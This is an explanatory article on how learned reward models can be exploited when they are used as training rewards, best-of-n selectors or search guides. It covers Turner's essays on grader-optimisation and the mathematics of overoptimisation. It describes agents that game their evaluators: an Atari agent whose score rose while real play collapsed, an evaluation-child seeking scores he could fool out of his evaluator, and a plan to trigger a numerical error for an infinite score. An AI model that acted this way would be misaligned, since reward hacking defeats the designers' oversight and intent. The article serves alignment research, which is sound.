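# Learned models of human judgement as search guides and as objectives: whether guidance is exploited less

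## What it means for a learned evaluator to guide a search or to be its objective

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge an output, such as an answer to a question, one step of a calculation or a whole plan of action. The prediction is usually a single number. Most papers call these models reward models. Engineers build them because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare several thousand outputs, and a model trained on those comparisons can then score any number of others.

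A learned evaluator only approximates the true objective, which is what the designer wants, and it scores some outputs higher than they deserve. Any process that looks for high scores will tend to find those outputs, because overrating moves them towards the top. The question is whether this does less damage when the score only guides a search, by setting what the search tries first, than when a high score is the objective.

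### How comparisons become a score

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore read a prompt $x$ with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The standard way to turn these marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it as

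$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $r$ the score. In practice $r$ is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number, and training adjusts the weights until the recorded preferences come out as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every response leaves all the predictions as they were, so a score of 9 means nothing by itself, while a lead of 2 points means a predicted 88% chance that a person would choose the higher-scoring response.

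The comparisons constrain the scores only for outputs similar to those annotators saw, and elsewhere the model extrapolates. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the effect on a small open evaluator that judges summaries. On English text like its training data, its choice matched people's preference 72.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.29% when the researchers translated the source texts into French, Spanish or German, and to 65.69% when they translated the summaries instead. Unfamiliar outputs therefore reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did.

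LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. Under mild corruption of the responses, accuracy fell faster than the evaluator's confidence; only under heavy corruption did confidence come down to match. An evaluator of this sort is therefore at its most overconfident on outputs that are somewhat strange, which is presumably where a moderate amount of optimisation arrives first. (The evaluator is an old one, and the exact percentages should not carry much weight.)

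Translation and random typos change text without regard to its score, whereas optimisation changes it to raise the score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the evaluator predicts preferences on the outputs that annotators compared and how well it predicts them on the optimised system's outputs. Harder optimisation may lead the system to produce more responses unlike the labelled ones.

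### When a gap becomes exploitation

An evaluator can be wrong without being exploited. If it overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and the best one is still chosen. Exploitation, also known as reward hacking or overoptimisation, is optimisation that raises the evaluator's score while the true objective stalls or falls. Average accuracy on held-out comparisons is a fairly weak measure of safety under optimisation. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, the relevant measure is how far the optimiser's chosen output falls short of the best available one, and an evaluator that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the chosen output.

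Exploitation shows up over time as a growing gap between the evaluator's score and actual performance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari video games, in which researchers froze a fully trained evaluator and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's evaluator score rose while its actual game score plummeted. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a milder version in a language model trained to answer medical questions using a grader that marks answers against written rubrics. For about 240 training steps, the grader's score and a separate, more trustworthy score rose together. The more trustworthy score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%.

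### The three roles

A learned evaluator can enter a system as a training reward, as a final selector or as a guide.

When the evaluator serves as a **training reward**, its scores change the system's weights. The system generates outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The algorithm is commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works by many small updates. Training usually starts from a base model, the generator before any optimisation against the evaluator, and subtracts a penalty from the score for moving away from that model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the base model's. Whether anyone should build an agent that aims at high evaluations is a separate dispute.

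As a **final selector**, the evaluator picks the output that the system returns, and no weights change. The standard method, best-of-n sampling, draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measure how far this moves the output distribution with the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 8.4 nats for 12,500.

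If nothing else checks the result, best-of-n returns whichever of the n candidates the evaluator scores highest. The evaluator is then the objective for choosing the output, and experiments have found that best-of-n can exploit it. Liu, Shi and Sun describe best-of-n as using the evaluator "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". This is accurate in that the model's weights aren't trained on the evaluator's score, but it makes the method sound less open to exploitation than it is.

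As a **guide**, the evaluator determines where to look, while a separate check, such as a proof checker, a laboratory measurement or an environment's own reward, determines what to accept. Classical planning, the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, is a clear example. A heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, and the search explores the most promising states first. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write such heuristics as Python programs. These programs estimate distance rather than human approval, so they aren't learned evaluators in the strict sense, but they guide the search in the same way. The planner returns only sequences of legal actions that reach the goal, so a bad heuristic changes how long the search takes but can't make an invalid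 plan valid.

Search over reasoning steps is harder to classify. Beam search builds outputs step by step, keeping only the few highest-scoring partial outputs at each stage and permanently discarding the rest, which is called pruning. The scores may come from a process reward model, a learned evaluator that scores each step of reasoning, or from a value model, which predicts how well a partial output or position will turn out. Tree search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, keeps the alternatives and can return to a branch that looked poor at first. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between irreversible pruning and backtracking. But in its diagram of a typical guided search, the evaluator both scores branches to direct the expansion and picks the finished candidate. Much of what is called guidance therefore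 uses the evaluator as both a guide and a final selector, and the algorithm's name doesn't show which roles it has.

| Method | What the score does | What settles the output |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the evaluator's score | Changes the weights | The evaluator, by way of the new weights |
| Best-of-n with no other check | Ranks finished outputs | The evaluator |
| Beam search | Keeps a few partial outputs and prunes the rest | The evaluator, unless a separate check follows |
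| Tree search with a value model | Orders the branches | The evaluator or a separate check, depending on the design |
| Heuristic planning | Orders the states | The planner's own test of the goal |

### Two plans in every role

Suppose plan A is truly worth 8, and the evaluator scores it 7. Plan B is truly worth 3, and the evaluator scores it 9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator predicts that 88% of people would choose B. If true worth is measured on the same scale, more than 99% would actually choose A.

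A final selector returns B. The system's owner sees a score 2 points better than the alternative and gets a plan 5 points worse.

Now suppose the evaluator is the training reward for a base model that proposes A and B equally often. The average score starts at 8 and the average true worth at 5.5. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the optimal model gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the output's score. With $\tau = 1$, the share of B rises to 88%. Training then exploits the evaluator's error, because the average score climbs to about 8.8 while the average worth drops to about 3.6. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only B, so the average score is 9 and the average worth is 3.

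When the evaluator is used as a guide, the search tests B first because B scores higher. B fails the separate check, which requires a true worth of at least 6, so the search moves on to A, which passes. The evaluator's error is the same as before, but here it only wastes one test.

A pruner that keeps only the top plan discards A before the check runs. The check then rejects B, and the search has no plans left. The evaluator has caused no bad output, but it has permanently removed the good plan from the search.

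An evaluator's error can do three kinds of harm: it can produce a bad output, waste effort or lose an option. Planning theory has long had names for the properties that rule out the first and third. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) calls a search sound if every plan it returns is a solution, and complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Bad outputs violate soundness, and lost options violate completeness. Wasted effort violates neither, but it can make a search run out of time. Corrêa and colleagues gave each planner 30 minutes per task on 720 tasks. Search without guidance solved 120 of them, search with a well-known general heuristic solved 243, and search with heuristics from the language model DeepSeek R1 solved 373. Search with heuristics from a much smaller version of R1 solved only 214, fewer than with the general heuristic. In that experiment, a weak guide reduced the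 number of tasks solved but never produced a wrong plan.

Planning also shows how a search can lose an option even when it is free to backtrack. The search algorithm A* always explores next the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost, and it prunes any state whose estimate is infinite. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) describe a puzzle in which a worker walks one way along a path, collecting single-use spanners to tighten the loose nuts at the end. Their heuristic marks a state as hopeless when too few spanners remain within reach. If it marks a state as hopeless by mistake, the search cuts off every plan that runs through that state. Pereira and colleagues guard against this by accepting only heuristics with a machine-checked proof that they never overestimate the remaining cost, a proof that a model of human judgement lacks.

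The same requirement has a second purpose. If a heuristic overestimates by a finite amount, A* still returns a valid plan, but possibly a longer one than necessary. The validity test doesn't measure length, so it doesn't detect the guide's error. The same problem can arise with plans A and B. If the check's threshold is lowered from 6 to 2, B passes, and a search that stops at its first success returns B, as the final selector did. A search that kept testing and returned the plan with the highest measured worth would still find A. So calling an evaluator a "guide" is safe only to the extent that the check is about as strict as the true objective, or that the search doesn't stop at the first plan that passes.

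### What would count as evidence

A controlled test would use the same evaluator as a guide and as an objective, allow equal search effort in each role, and measure the true score independently of the evaluator, though each condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

A comparison of roles has to use the same evaluator in each, because an evaluator that does well in one role may not do well in another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 evaluators to select the best of 16 candidates and 17 evaluators as rewards in PPO training. Accuracy on its benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with results in selection but was only a rough guide to results in training. Some of the top-scoring evaluators hardly helped in training when they descended from a different base model than the system being trained. A study that used one evaluator for guidance and another for reward could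 easily mistake such a mismatch for an effect of the role.

Independent measurement usually means a gold reward model, a large evaluator whose scores researchers treat as true because human judgements are harder to collect. Coste and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to label the training data for evaluators of between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then used those evaluators for both best-of-n and PPO. This satisfies the first and third conditions but not the second. Best-of-n stopped at a divergence of 8.4 nats, while the PPO plots run to 150, and the two methods calculate divergence differently, so even equal values wouldn't mean equal effort. The experiment also doesn't test guidance, because the evaluator is the objective in both methods.

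A guided search has a separate check and a bare final selector has none, so if the guided system does better, the check may account for all of the improvement. In the two-plan example, the guide did not harm the output, but it made the search less efficient than testing the plans in random order, which would also return A and would waste half a test on average instead of a whole one. A fair comparison therefore gives the same check to both sides, or at least includes an unguided search with the check. It also has to count unsolved problems and wasted tests along with bad outputs, since a system that returns nothing produces no bad outputs. Finally, the check must not share the evaluator's mistakes. A second evaluator trained on the same comparisons might well give plan B a 9 too.

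## The argument about agents that aim at high evaluations

The evaluator in the two-plan example overrated plan B by accident, but an agent that plans to get a high score could produce overrated plans deliberately. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in three essays in late 2022 that nobody should design such an agent. Turner calls the part that scores plans a "grader", which can be a learned evaluator, a formula or a simulated person. The second essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), calls this design "grader-optimization".

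### Evaluation-child and value-child

Suppose engineers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would yield, and they train an actor to propose the plans with the highest grades. If the training works perfectly, the actor aims for high grades and makes diamonds only when doing so earns one. Any realistic grader greatly overrates some plans, and there can be many of them because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A weak actor doesn't find these plans, so the best-graded plan it can come up with is one that really makes diamonds. A stronger actor finds the overrated plans and prefers them, so the design can pass early tests and fail later.

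Turner illustrates this with a mother who can choose what her son, who misbehaves at school, will care about. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well. Evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, which he predicts with a mental model of her. At first the two boys act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realising it she gives higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the gym. Evaluation-child starts to spend slightly less time on schoolwork and more around the gym. Once he is clever enough to work out her whole rating procedure, he finds a meaningless scribble on a blackboard that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child may be just as clever, but he has no reason to seek out the scribble, because it wouldn't help him work hard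 or behave well.

Turner doesn't think a simpler goal would help. Even if the goal is as clear as picking five flowers, an actor that aims at the grade for picking them is still looking for anything that earns the grade. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner credits the researcher Evan Hubinger with one exception, a rule that gives 1 to a single prescribed plan and 0 to everything else. This rule can't be exploited, but it only helps designers who already know which plan they want.

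### Having a grader and working for the grade

Turner narrowed the argument in a note added in December 2022, after some readers took it as an attack on planning or on graders of any kind. The note limits the term "grader-optimiser" to agents that mainly or solely optimise the grader's output. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader-optimiser, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is just using a grader.

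The difference is in what the agent's decisions depend on. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in the comments, explained it with CoinRun, a video game in which one agent can learn to head for a coin and another to head for the right-hand end of the level. The two behave identically while the coin is at that end, but if the coin is somewhere else, only the first agent goes to it. "Motive" in this debate means that kind of dependence and needn't involve feelings.

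Turner also describes how value-child might think. He arrives at school, his friends start talking about a video game, and he predicts that he will daydream about it in his maths class, so he makes an excuse about a homework problem and walks away. He has compared two plans and picked the better one, but he did so because of his prediction about the class, not because he was looking for a plan that he would rate highly.

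Training is outside the argument altogether. An engineer who rewards an agent each time it touches a diamond is changing the agent's weights, and the agent that results may aim at diamonds, at reward or at something else. (Experiments on whether training produces reward-seeking come later.)

### Where a short list of plans comes from

Turner remarked that people usually consider about three plans, far fewer than a search over all possible plans would cover. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a short list is not safer by itself, because safety depends on how the plans got onto it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one in a million of a generator's plans fools the grader. A list of 12,500 plans from that generator then has about a 1.2% chance of containing at least one that fools the grader. If a different generator has learned to please the grader, and half of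 its plans fool it, a list of three has an 87.5% chance of containing at least one.

Shah then considered three reasons why a short list might be safe after all. The plans could resemble those people have already tried, which Shah thought would really help until someone needed a new kind of plan. They could come from a safe subset, but someone would have to say what the subset is and why the agent stays inside it. Or the selection among plans could be fairly weak, in which case the system probably isn't very capable.

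In the third essay, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), Turner answers that an agent that can think about its own thinking will restrict its own search. Vivek Hebbar had sketched the reasoning in a comment. Such an agent can evaluate the plan "search as widely as possible and take whatever I rate highest", predict that the search would turn up something that fools it, and so reject the plan. This seems right, but it requires an agent that can predict roughly where its own judgement fails. Best-of-n sampling and ordinary beam search don't make such predictions, so they can't use this defence.

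### Whether the conflict only moves inside the agent

Turner objects that in grader-optimisation, one part of the system tries to trick another. Several commenters doubted that value-child avoids this. One of them, tailcalled, imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, asking a friend to operate, and dying because he overrated the plan. Turner accepted that this could happen but replied that value-child doesn't look for such mistakes, whereas evaluation-child does.

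Turner concedes more in an example of motivated reasoning. Someone who wants a golden laptop tells themselves that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. The desire for the laptop has shaped the plan to appeal to the desire to help people, in the same way that the actor tricks the grader, but within one person. Turner expected the problem to disappear in agents smart enough to settle such conflicts internally, but gave little argument for this.

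Steven Byrnes argued that the conflict between the designer and the machine remains whichever way the agent is built. A designer who wants diamonds can build an agent that pursues diamonds as the agent understands them, or one that pursues diamonds as a grader understands them. Either understanding can differ from the designer's, and a capable agent will find the places where it does. The conflict is easier to overlook in the first design because the designer is no longer involved.

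How bad this is depends on how values fail. The third essay describes values as collections of small, context-dependent influences on decisions, which Turner calls shards. Someone who loses the habit of salivating at the word "candy" still values candy, so a value can survive a good deal of damage. Shah answered that he wasn't worried about values missing pieces. If trainers reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks because those thoughts led to diamonds, the agent may later fill the universe with clear quartz without fooling itself.

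### Whether planning is too useful to avoid

A commenter on the first essay objected that people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans because such systems work and have no safe substitute, so advising against them doesn't solve the problem. Wei Dai added that an AI system that doesn't search for the best-rated plan would lose to one that does in a fair economic contest. Turner thought the opposite, since an agent that searches everywhere has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own search. But Turner also said that planning itself is unavoidable and wasn't the target of the criticism, and didn't claim to have a method for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

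Wei Dai's second point is harder to answer. People are the best available examples of agents with values of their own, and they still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI system as capable as a whole society would have to search about as much as that society does, and might come across dangerous ideas about as often.

An intermediate option is to limit what the planner may propose. Turner expected the problem to be fairly mild for an agent that seeks approval for choices from a very small set, and serious once a single action can be three paragraphs of English. David Lindner, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), describes a training method that limits how far ahead the agent can plan and relies on human feedback to account for longer-term consequences. The feedback rewards plans that people understand and expect to turn out well. Human judgement is still the training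 reward, but the method protects against exploitation by giving the agent less reason to find plans that its overseers can't follow. It presumably also rules out some plans that are good but hard to understand.

### Getting the right values in

Shah mainly objected that Turner had compared a grader-optimiser that goes wrong with a value-child who learned the intended values. The mother might instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenges that take hard work, keeps enrolling in harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

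Foster replied that a grader-optimiser needs both training that produces an actor that aims at the grade and a grader that withstands everything the actor can think of. An agent like value-child needs only training that produces an actor that aims at diamonds. Another participant wrote the difficulty as $d_{\text{instil}} + d_{\text{eval}}$ for the grader-optimiser and $d_{\text{instil}}$ for the agent like value-child.

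Shah accepted the sum but thought the extra term was near zero. If the system holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera during training and the trainers are fooled into rewarding it, they have trained a system that makes pictures of diamonds. To avoid this, they must be able to judge its plans accurately, and if they can do that, they already have a robust grader. Shah also noted a weakness in this reasoning, which is that an 80% solution to judging plans might be enough to instil a value, while a grader that an actor is trying to fool might need a solution better than 99%.

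Much of the disagreement is about that gap. An evaluator used only in training has to judge the plans the system produces during training, while a grader that stays in charge has to judge whatever a more capable system comes up with later. Another comment in the thread replied that neither design is safe to leave alone as the agent gets smarter, and that a good grader would reject plans that strengthen the actor without strengthening the grader. The second claim is true, but it assumes a grader that can recognise such plans.

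Foster eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which design is better, but still thought agents like value-child seemed more promising on balance. Shah leaned towards grader-optimisers if forced to choose, because people often don't know what they want and would like a system that helps them work it out. Turner introduced the second essay's points as "deeply important" and, on rereading it later, was still excited about it as "a nice medium-sized insight into cognition for agents".

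### What follows for selectors and guides

The argument that an imperfect grader leads to a bad outcome has four premises. Turner states three of them, and the fourth follows from the design of the actor and grader.

| Premise | What it concerns | Best-of-n from a base model | Guide with a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner aims at a high score | Motive | No | No, if the planner aims at the real goal |
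| Some plans score far too high | The evaluator | Yes | Yes |
| The search reaches those plans | Breadth, and the source of the plans | Depends on n and the base model | Depends on the search |
| A high score is enough to get a plan accepted | What settles the output | Yes | No |

How the agent was trained isn't among the premises. It enters only with the remedy, which assumes that training can produce a value-child.

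Turner's sample code for a diamond-seeking agent helps to separate an agent's motive from the breadth of its search. The agent starts with an empty plan and draws five modifications from a generative model. It adopts a modification if its "diamond shard" scores the predicted consequences above those of the current plan, and it repeats this before carrying the plan out. In the terms used here, the shard is a final selector with no separate check. The same comment that discussed growing agents considered two changes to this code. The first replaces the generative model with a brute-force search for whatever the shard scores highest, which would make fooling plans more likely by widening the search. Only the second gives the agent evaluation-child's motive, by having it score plans according to what its evaluator will output in the future. A plan to trigger a numerical error that makes the evaluator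 return infinity would then score very highly, although the original agent would reject it.

The argument predicts less about best-of-n sampling from a base model than it seems to. The base model writes its candidates without regard to the evaluator, so there is no reason to expect plans built to fool it. Selection still favours overrated candidates, and does so more as the number of candidates grows. The argument also does not predict how much exploitation to expect from a training reward, since it starts from a finished agent with a known motive. The Atari agent in the earlier example exploited its evaluator, and this can be explained without a theory of what the agent was aiming at.

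The fourth premise does not apply to a guide with a separate check. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, reaches a similar view from research on adversarial attacks. It considers "helper" models that assist in training or overseeing a main system, and predicts that the main system will exploit a helper more when the helper supplies the training signal, and less when the main system pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. In either case, the main system would be more dangerous if it were aware of its own situation or had more computing power to spend on finding an exploit.

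However, if the planner aims only at passing the check, the check becomes the new grader. Turner's argument then applies to it in full, and the outcome depends on whether a bad plan can pass. Turner doubted that people can verify good outcomes they couldn't have specified themselves, but limited this claim to plans carried out in the real world. The claim doesn't cover proof checkers, which accept valid proofs that nobody could have written down in advance and reject invalid ones, however persuasive. A panel of human reviewers offers much weaker protection against bad plans.

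Even with a sound check, the argument doesn't include an estimate of how much effort a bad guide wastes or how many good plans it prunes. These losses can occur even if the planner doesn't aim at high evaluations, but they can be worse if it does. If engineers reward the part that proposes plans whenever the guide selects one of its proposals, that part has a reason to propose plans that the guide will score highly. The check would still reject the bad plans, but the search could use its whole budget on proposals that score well and then fail the check.

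## The mathematics of picking the highest-scoring candidate

Best-of-n sampling favours outputs that the evaluator overrates. The harm this does depends mainly on how the evaluator's errors are distributed, and under the simplest assumption about that distribution it is surprisingly small.

### Why normal errors disappoint but do no harm

Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with the quality, $S = R + \varepsilon$. Suppose also that quality and error both follow normal distributions and that the error averages zero. The expected quality of an output with score $s$ is then

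$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S=s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality and $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of quality and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula as their simplest model of what happens when a system optimises an imperfect score. The fraction is the part of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real.

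When quality and noise have equal variances, the best of 16 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the average and is truly about 1.25 better. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 above the average and is truly about 2.3 better. The gap between score and true quality nearly doubles, but true quality also rises on average as the pool grows, because a positive fraction of the score advantage is always real. In experiments, however, Gao and colleagues saw true quality eventually fall. They concluded that either real errors break these assumptions or something besides independent noise is involved.

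### The largest useful pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, get a decline even from normal errors by changing the assumption about the candidates. In their model of one selection step, one candidate is correct and the other $n-1$ are wrong. The correct candidate is truly better by $\Delta$, and every score carries a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The correct candidate gets a single error, which averages zero. The wrong candidates get $n-1$ errors, and the luckiest of these is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ when $n$ is large. Once this bonus exceeds $\Delta$, the best wrong candidate outscores the correct one on average. The largest useful pool is therefore

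$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is about 2.6 candidates when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, about 16 when it is 2.33, and about 91 when it is 3. Cutting the evaluator's error to a third therefore raises the limit roughly 34-fold, which is why Dalal and colleagues advise working on the evaluator before widening the search. Their beam search produces $k^2$ candidates per step at width $k$, so a pool of 16 corresponds to a width of 4, the widest they tested.

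The formula depends heavily on the assumption that only one candidate is correct, however many the model draws. Under that assumption, picking at random also gets worse as the pool grows, from 50% correct with two candidates to 6% with 16. Picking by score beats picking at random at every pool size. With $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, it finds the correct candidate among 16 about 26% of the time, although 16 is six times the supposed limit. Dalal and colleagues call a single correct candidate the hardest case and describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe width. But a lower bound doesn't imply that larger widths are harmful, so it doesn't support their statement that widening the beam past the limit "actively degrades performance".

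In practice, a base model that answers a question correctly half the time will produce about eight correct answers in a pool of 16. With $\Delta/\sigma = 1$ and the same normal errors, best-of-2 is correct 63% of the time and best-of-16 about 86%, although the formula would stop the search at two candidates. Accuracy keeps rising because each additional $\sigma$ of score multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $e^{\Delta/\sigma}$, here about 2.7, so a higher score is always better evidence. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that for any constant share of correct answers, with equal spreads, the success rate approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows.

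Picking the highest-scoring candidate approaches its limit more slowly than a search with a separate check. Suppose one answer in ten is correct and a check recognises correct answers perfectly. A hundred draws are then all wrong only about 3 times in 100,000, and this failure rate falls exponentially with further draws. Yano and colleagues find that if an evaluator with normally distributed scores picks the answer instead, the failure rate falls at best roughly as a power of $n$.

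### Errors that make more search worse

For best-of-n to decline, wrong answers have to dominate among the very highest scores. Yano and colleagues show that this happens if the scores of wrong answers vary more than the scores of correct ones. Let correct answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, success first rises with $n$ and later falls towards zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

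$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad \text{where } g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 7 candidates if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at nearly 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula resembles the one from Dalal and colleagues, with $\sigma$ replaced by the difference between the two standard deviations. The difference matters here because a larger pool also contains more correct candidates, and errors raise some of their scores too.

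Ordinary accuracy tests can predict only the start of such a curve. Going from one candidate to two helps whenever a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, but at large $n$ the result depends only on the highest scores.

Even if errors are unrelated to quality, their distribution can stop the improvement or reverse it. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out the limits when true quality has a maximum. An extremely high score could come from a good output with a large error or a poor output with a slightly larger one. Under normal errors, the extra error a poor output needs becomes less plausible as the score rises, so the score remains informative. Under Laplace errors, which become rarer by a constant factor with each additional unit, the extra error is equally implausible at every height, so beyond some point a higher score adds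 no evidence of quality. Under heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100, so an extreme score is almost uninformative about quality.

The table applies these results to the earlier example, in which half the answers are correct and the true value of a correct answer is one point higher than that of an incorrect one.

| Distribution of errors | Share of correct picks as $n$ grows without limit |
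|---|---|
| Normal, same spread for all answers | 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 73% |
| Student-t | 50%, after an earlier peak |
| Normal, larger spread for wrong answers | 0%, after an earlier peak |

Best-of-n may approach these limits only at large $n$. It depends mostly on the top $1/n$ of scores, so a fault in the top thousandth hardly matters until $n$ is near a thousand. Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 candidates. With very heavy-tailed errors, the quality of the chosen candidate declined at every level of correlation between score and quality, and a stronger correlation only made the decline later and smaller. With a milder Student-t distribution (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. Improvement up to 512 candidates therefore doesn't justify drawing 5,000. In one simulation with larger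 errors on poor outputs, quality declined even though the evaluator's ranking accuracy was 83%.

Real evaluators seem to fail this way less often than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested several on pools of answers that a computer could mark, and found that failures at the top of the score range were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also deliberately caused a failure by showing one evaluator 256 answers to each maths problem without the problem. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. They found no statistically reliable decline when the input included the problem, or when it kept a place for the problem but hid the text. The answers were the same throughout, so changing the evaluator's input format was enough to make its highest scores less reliable.

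### A limit that doesn't depend on the evaluator

Best-of-n can also raise the chance of a harmful output to at most $n$ times the base model's rate, however bad the evaluator is. It can return an output only if the base model draws it, and the chance of drawing it in $n$ tries is at most $n$ times the chance in one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this limit in its proofs. If the base model produces some catastrophic failure once in 100,000 outputs, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 100,000, even if the evaluator gives that failure the top score every time. The limit is useful only for rare failures. If the base model fails one time in ten, the limit reaches 100% at ten candidates.

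Adding candidates raises the cap on the probability of selecting a rare failure much faster than it raises the benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, if true quality is normally distributed, no rule for selecting among $n$ candidates can gain more than $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations over the average, and it uses this limit as a benchmark for more cautious rules. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the gain from a perfect evaluator from about 1.8 standard deviations to 3.2, while the cap on a rare failure rises from 16 times its original probability to 1,000 times.

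Selecting at every step removes most of this protection. Suppose an output has ten steps and the evaluator picks the best of four continuations at each. Each step can multiply a probability by up to 4, so the cap for the whole output is $4^{10}$, or about a million. Picking the best of four complete outputs requires generating the same amount of text, but the cap is only 4.

A factor of a million is the worst case, but a much smaller factor would still be harmful. Suppose the 1-in-100,000 failure consists of ten bad steps, each with a probability of about 32%, and the evaluator always scores the bad step highest. The bad step appears among four continuations 78% of the time, so all ten bad steps occur in about 8% of outputs.

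In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule that makes the cap an explicit choice. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest score that at most a fraction $q$ of random draws exceed. If the trusted distribution is the base model, the quantilizer can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of $1/q$, so with $q = 1/16$ it has the same cap as best-of-16. Its outputs also score higher on average, at about the 97th percentile compared with the 94th, because they all come from the top sixteenth. But it needs enough draws to locate the top sixteenth accurately.

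*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random apple is very likely to be fine, whereas choosing as hard as possible might mean choosing only among bad ones. The essay also acknowledges that someone has to supply the trusted distribution and decide how much risk to accept, and that choosing more selectively can seem to improve results until they fail, perhaps suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents whose reward signal is wrong in places. It likewise takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent could adjust it.

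### Why training has no built-in cap

Best-of-n always draws from the base model, but each training update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues use this difference to explain why KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$ in best-of-n but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. An output's probability can also compound across updates. If one update can at most double it, twenty updates can multiply it by about a million, and the method itself doesn't limit the number of updates.

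A KL penalty also restrains training, but how much it lets an output's probability rise depends on the range of scores and on $\tau$. The optimal penalised model gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability times $e^{r/\tau}$. If scores lie within a range of width $B$, no probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{B/\tau}$, which is about 22,000 for a range of 10 points and $\tau = 1$. If the scores have no upper limit, the factor has no upper limit either.

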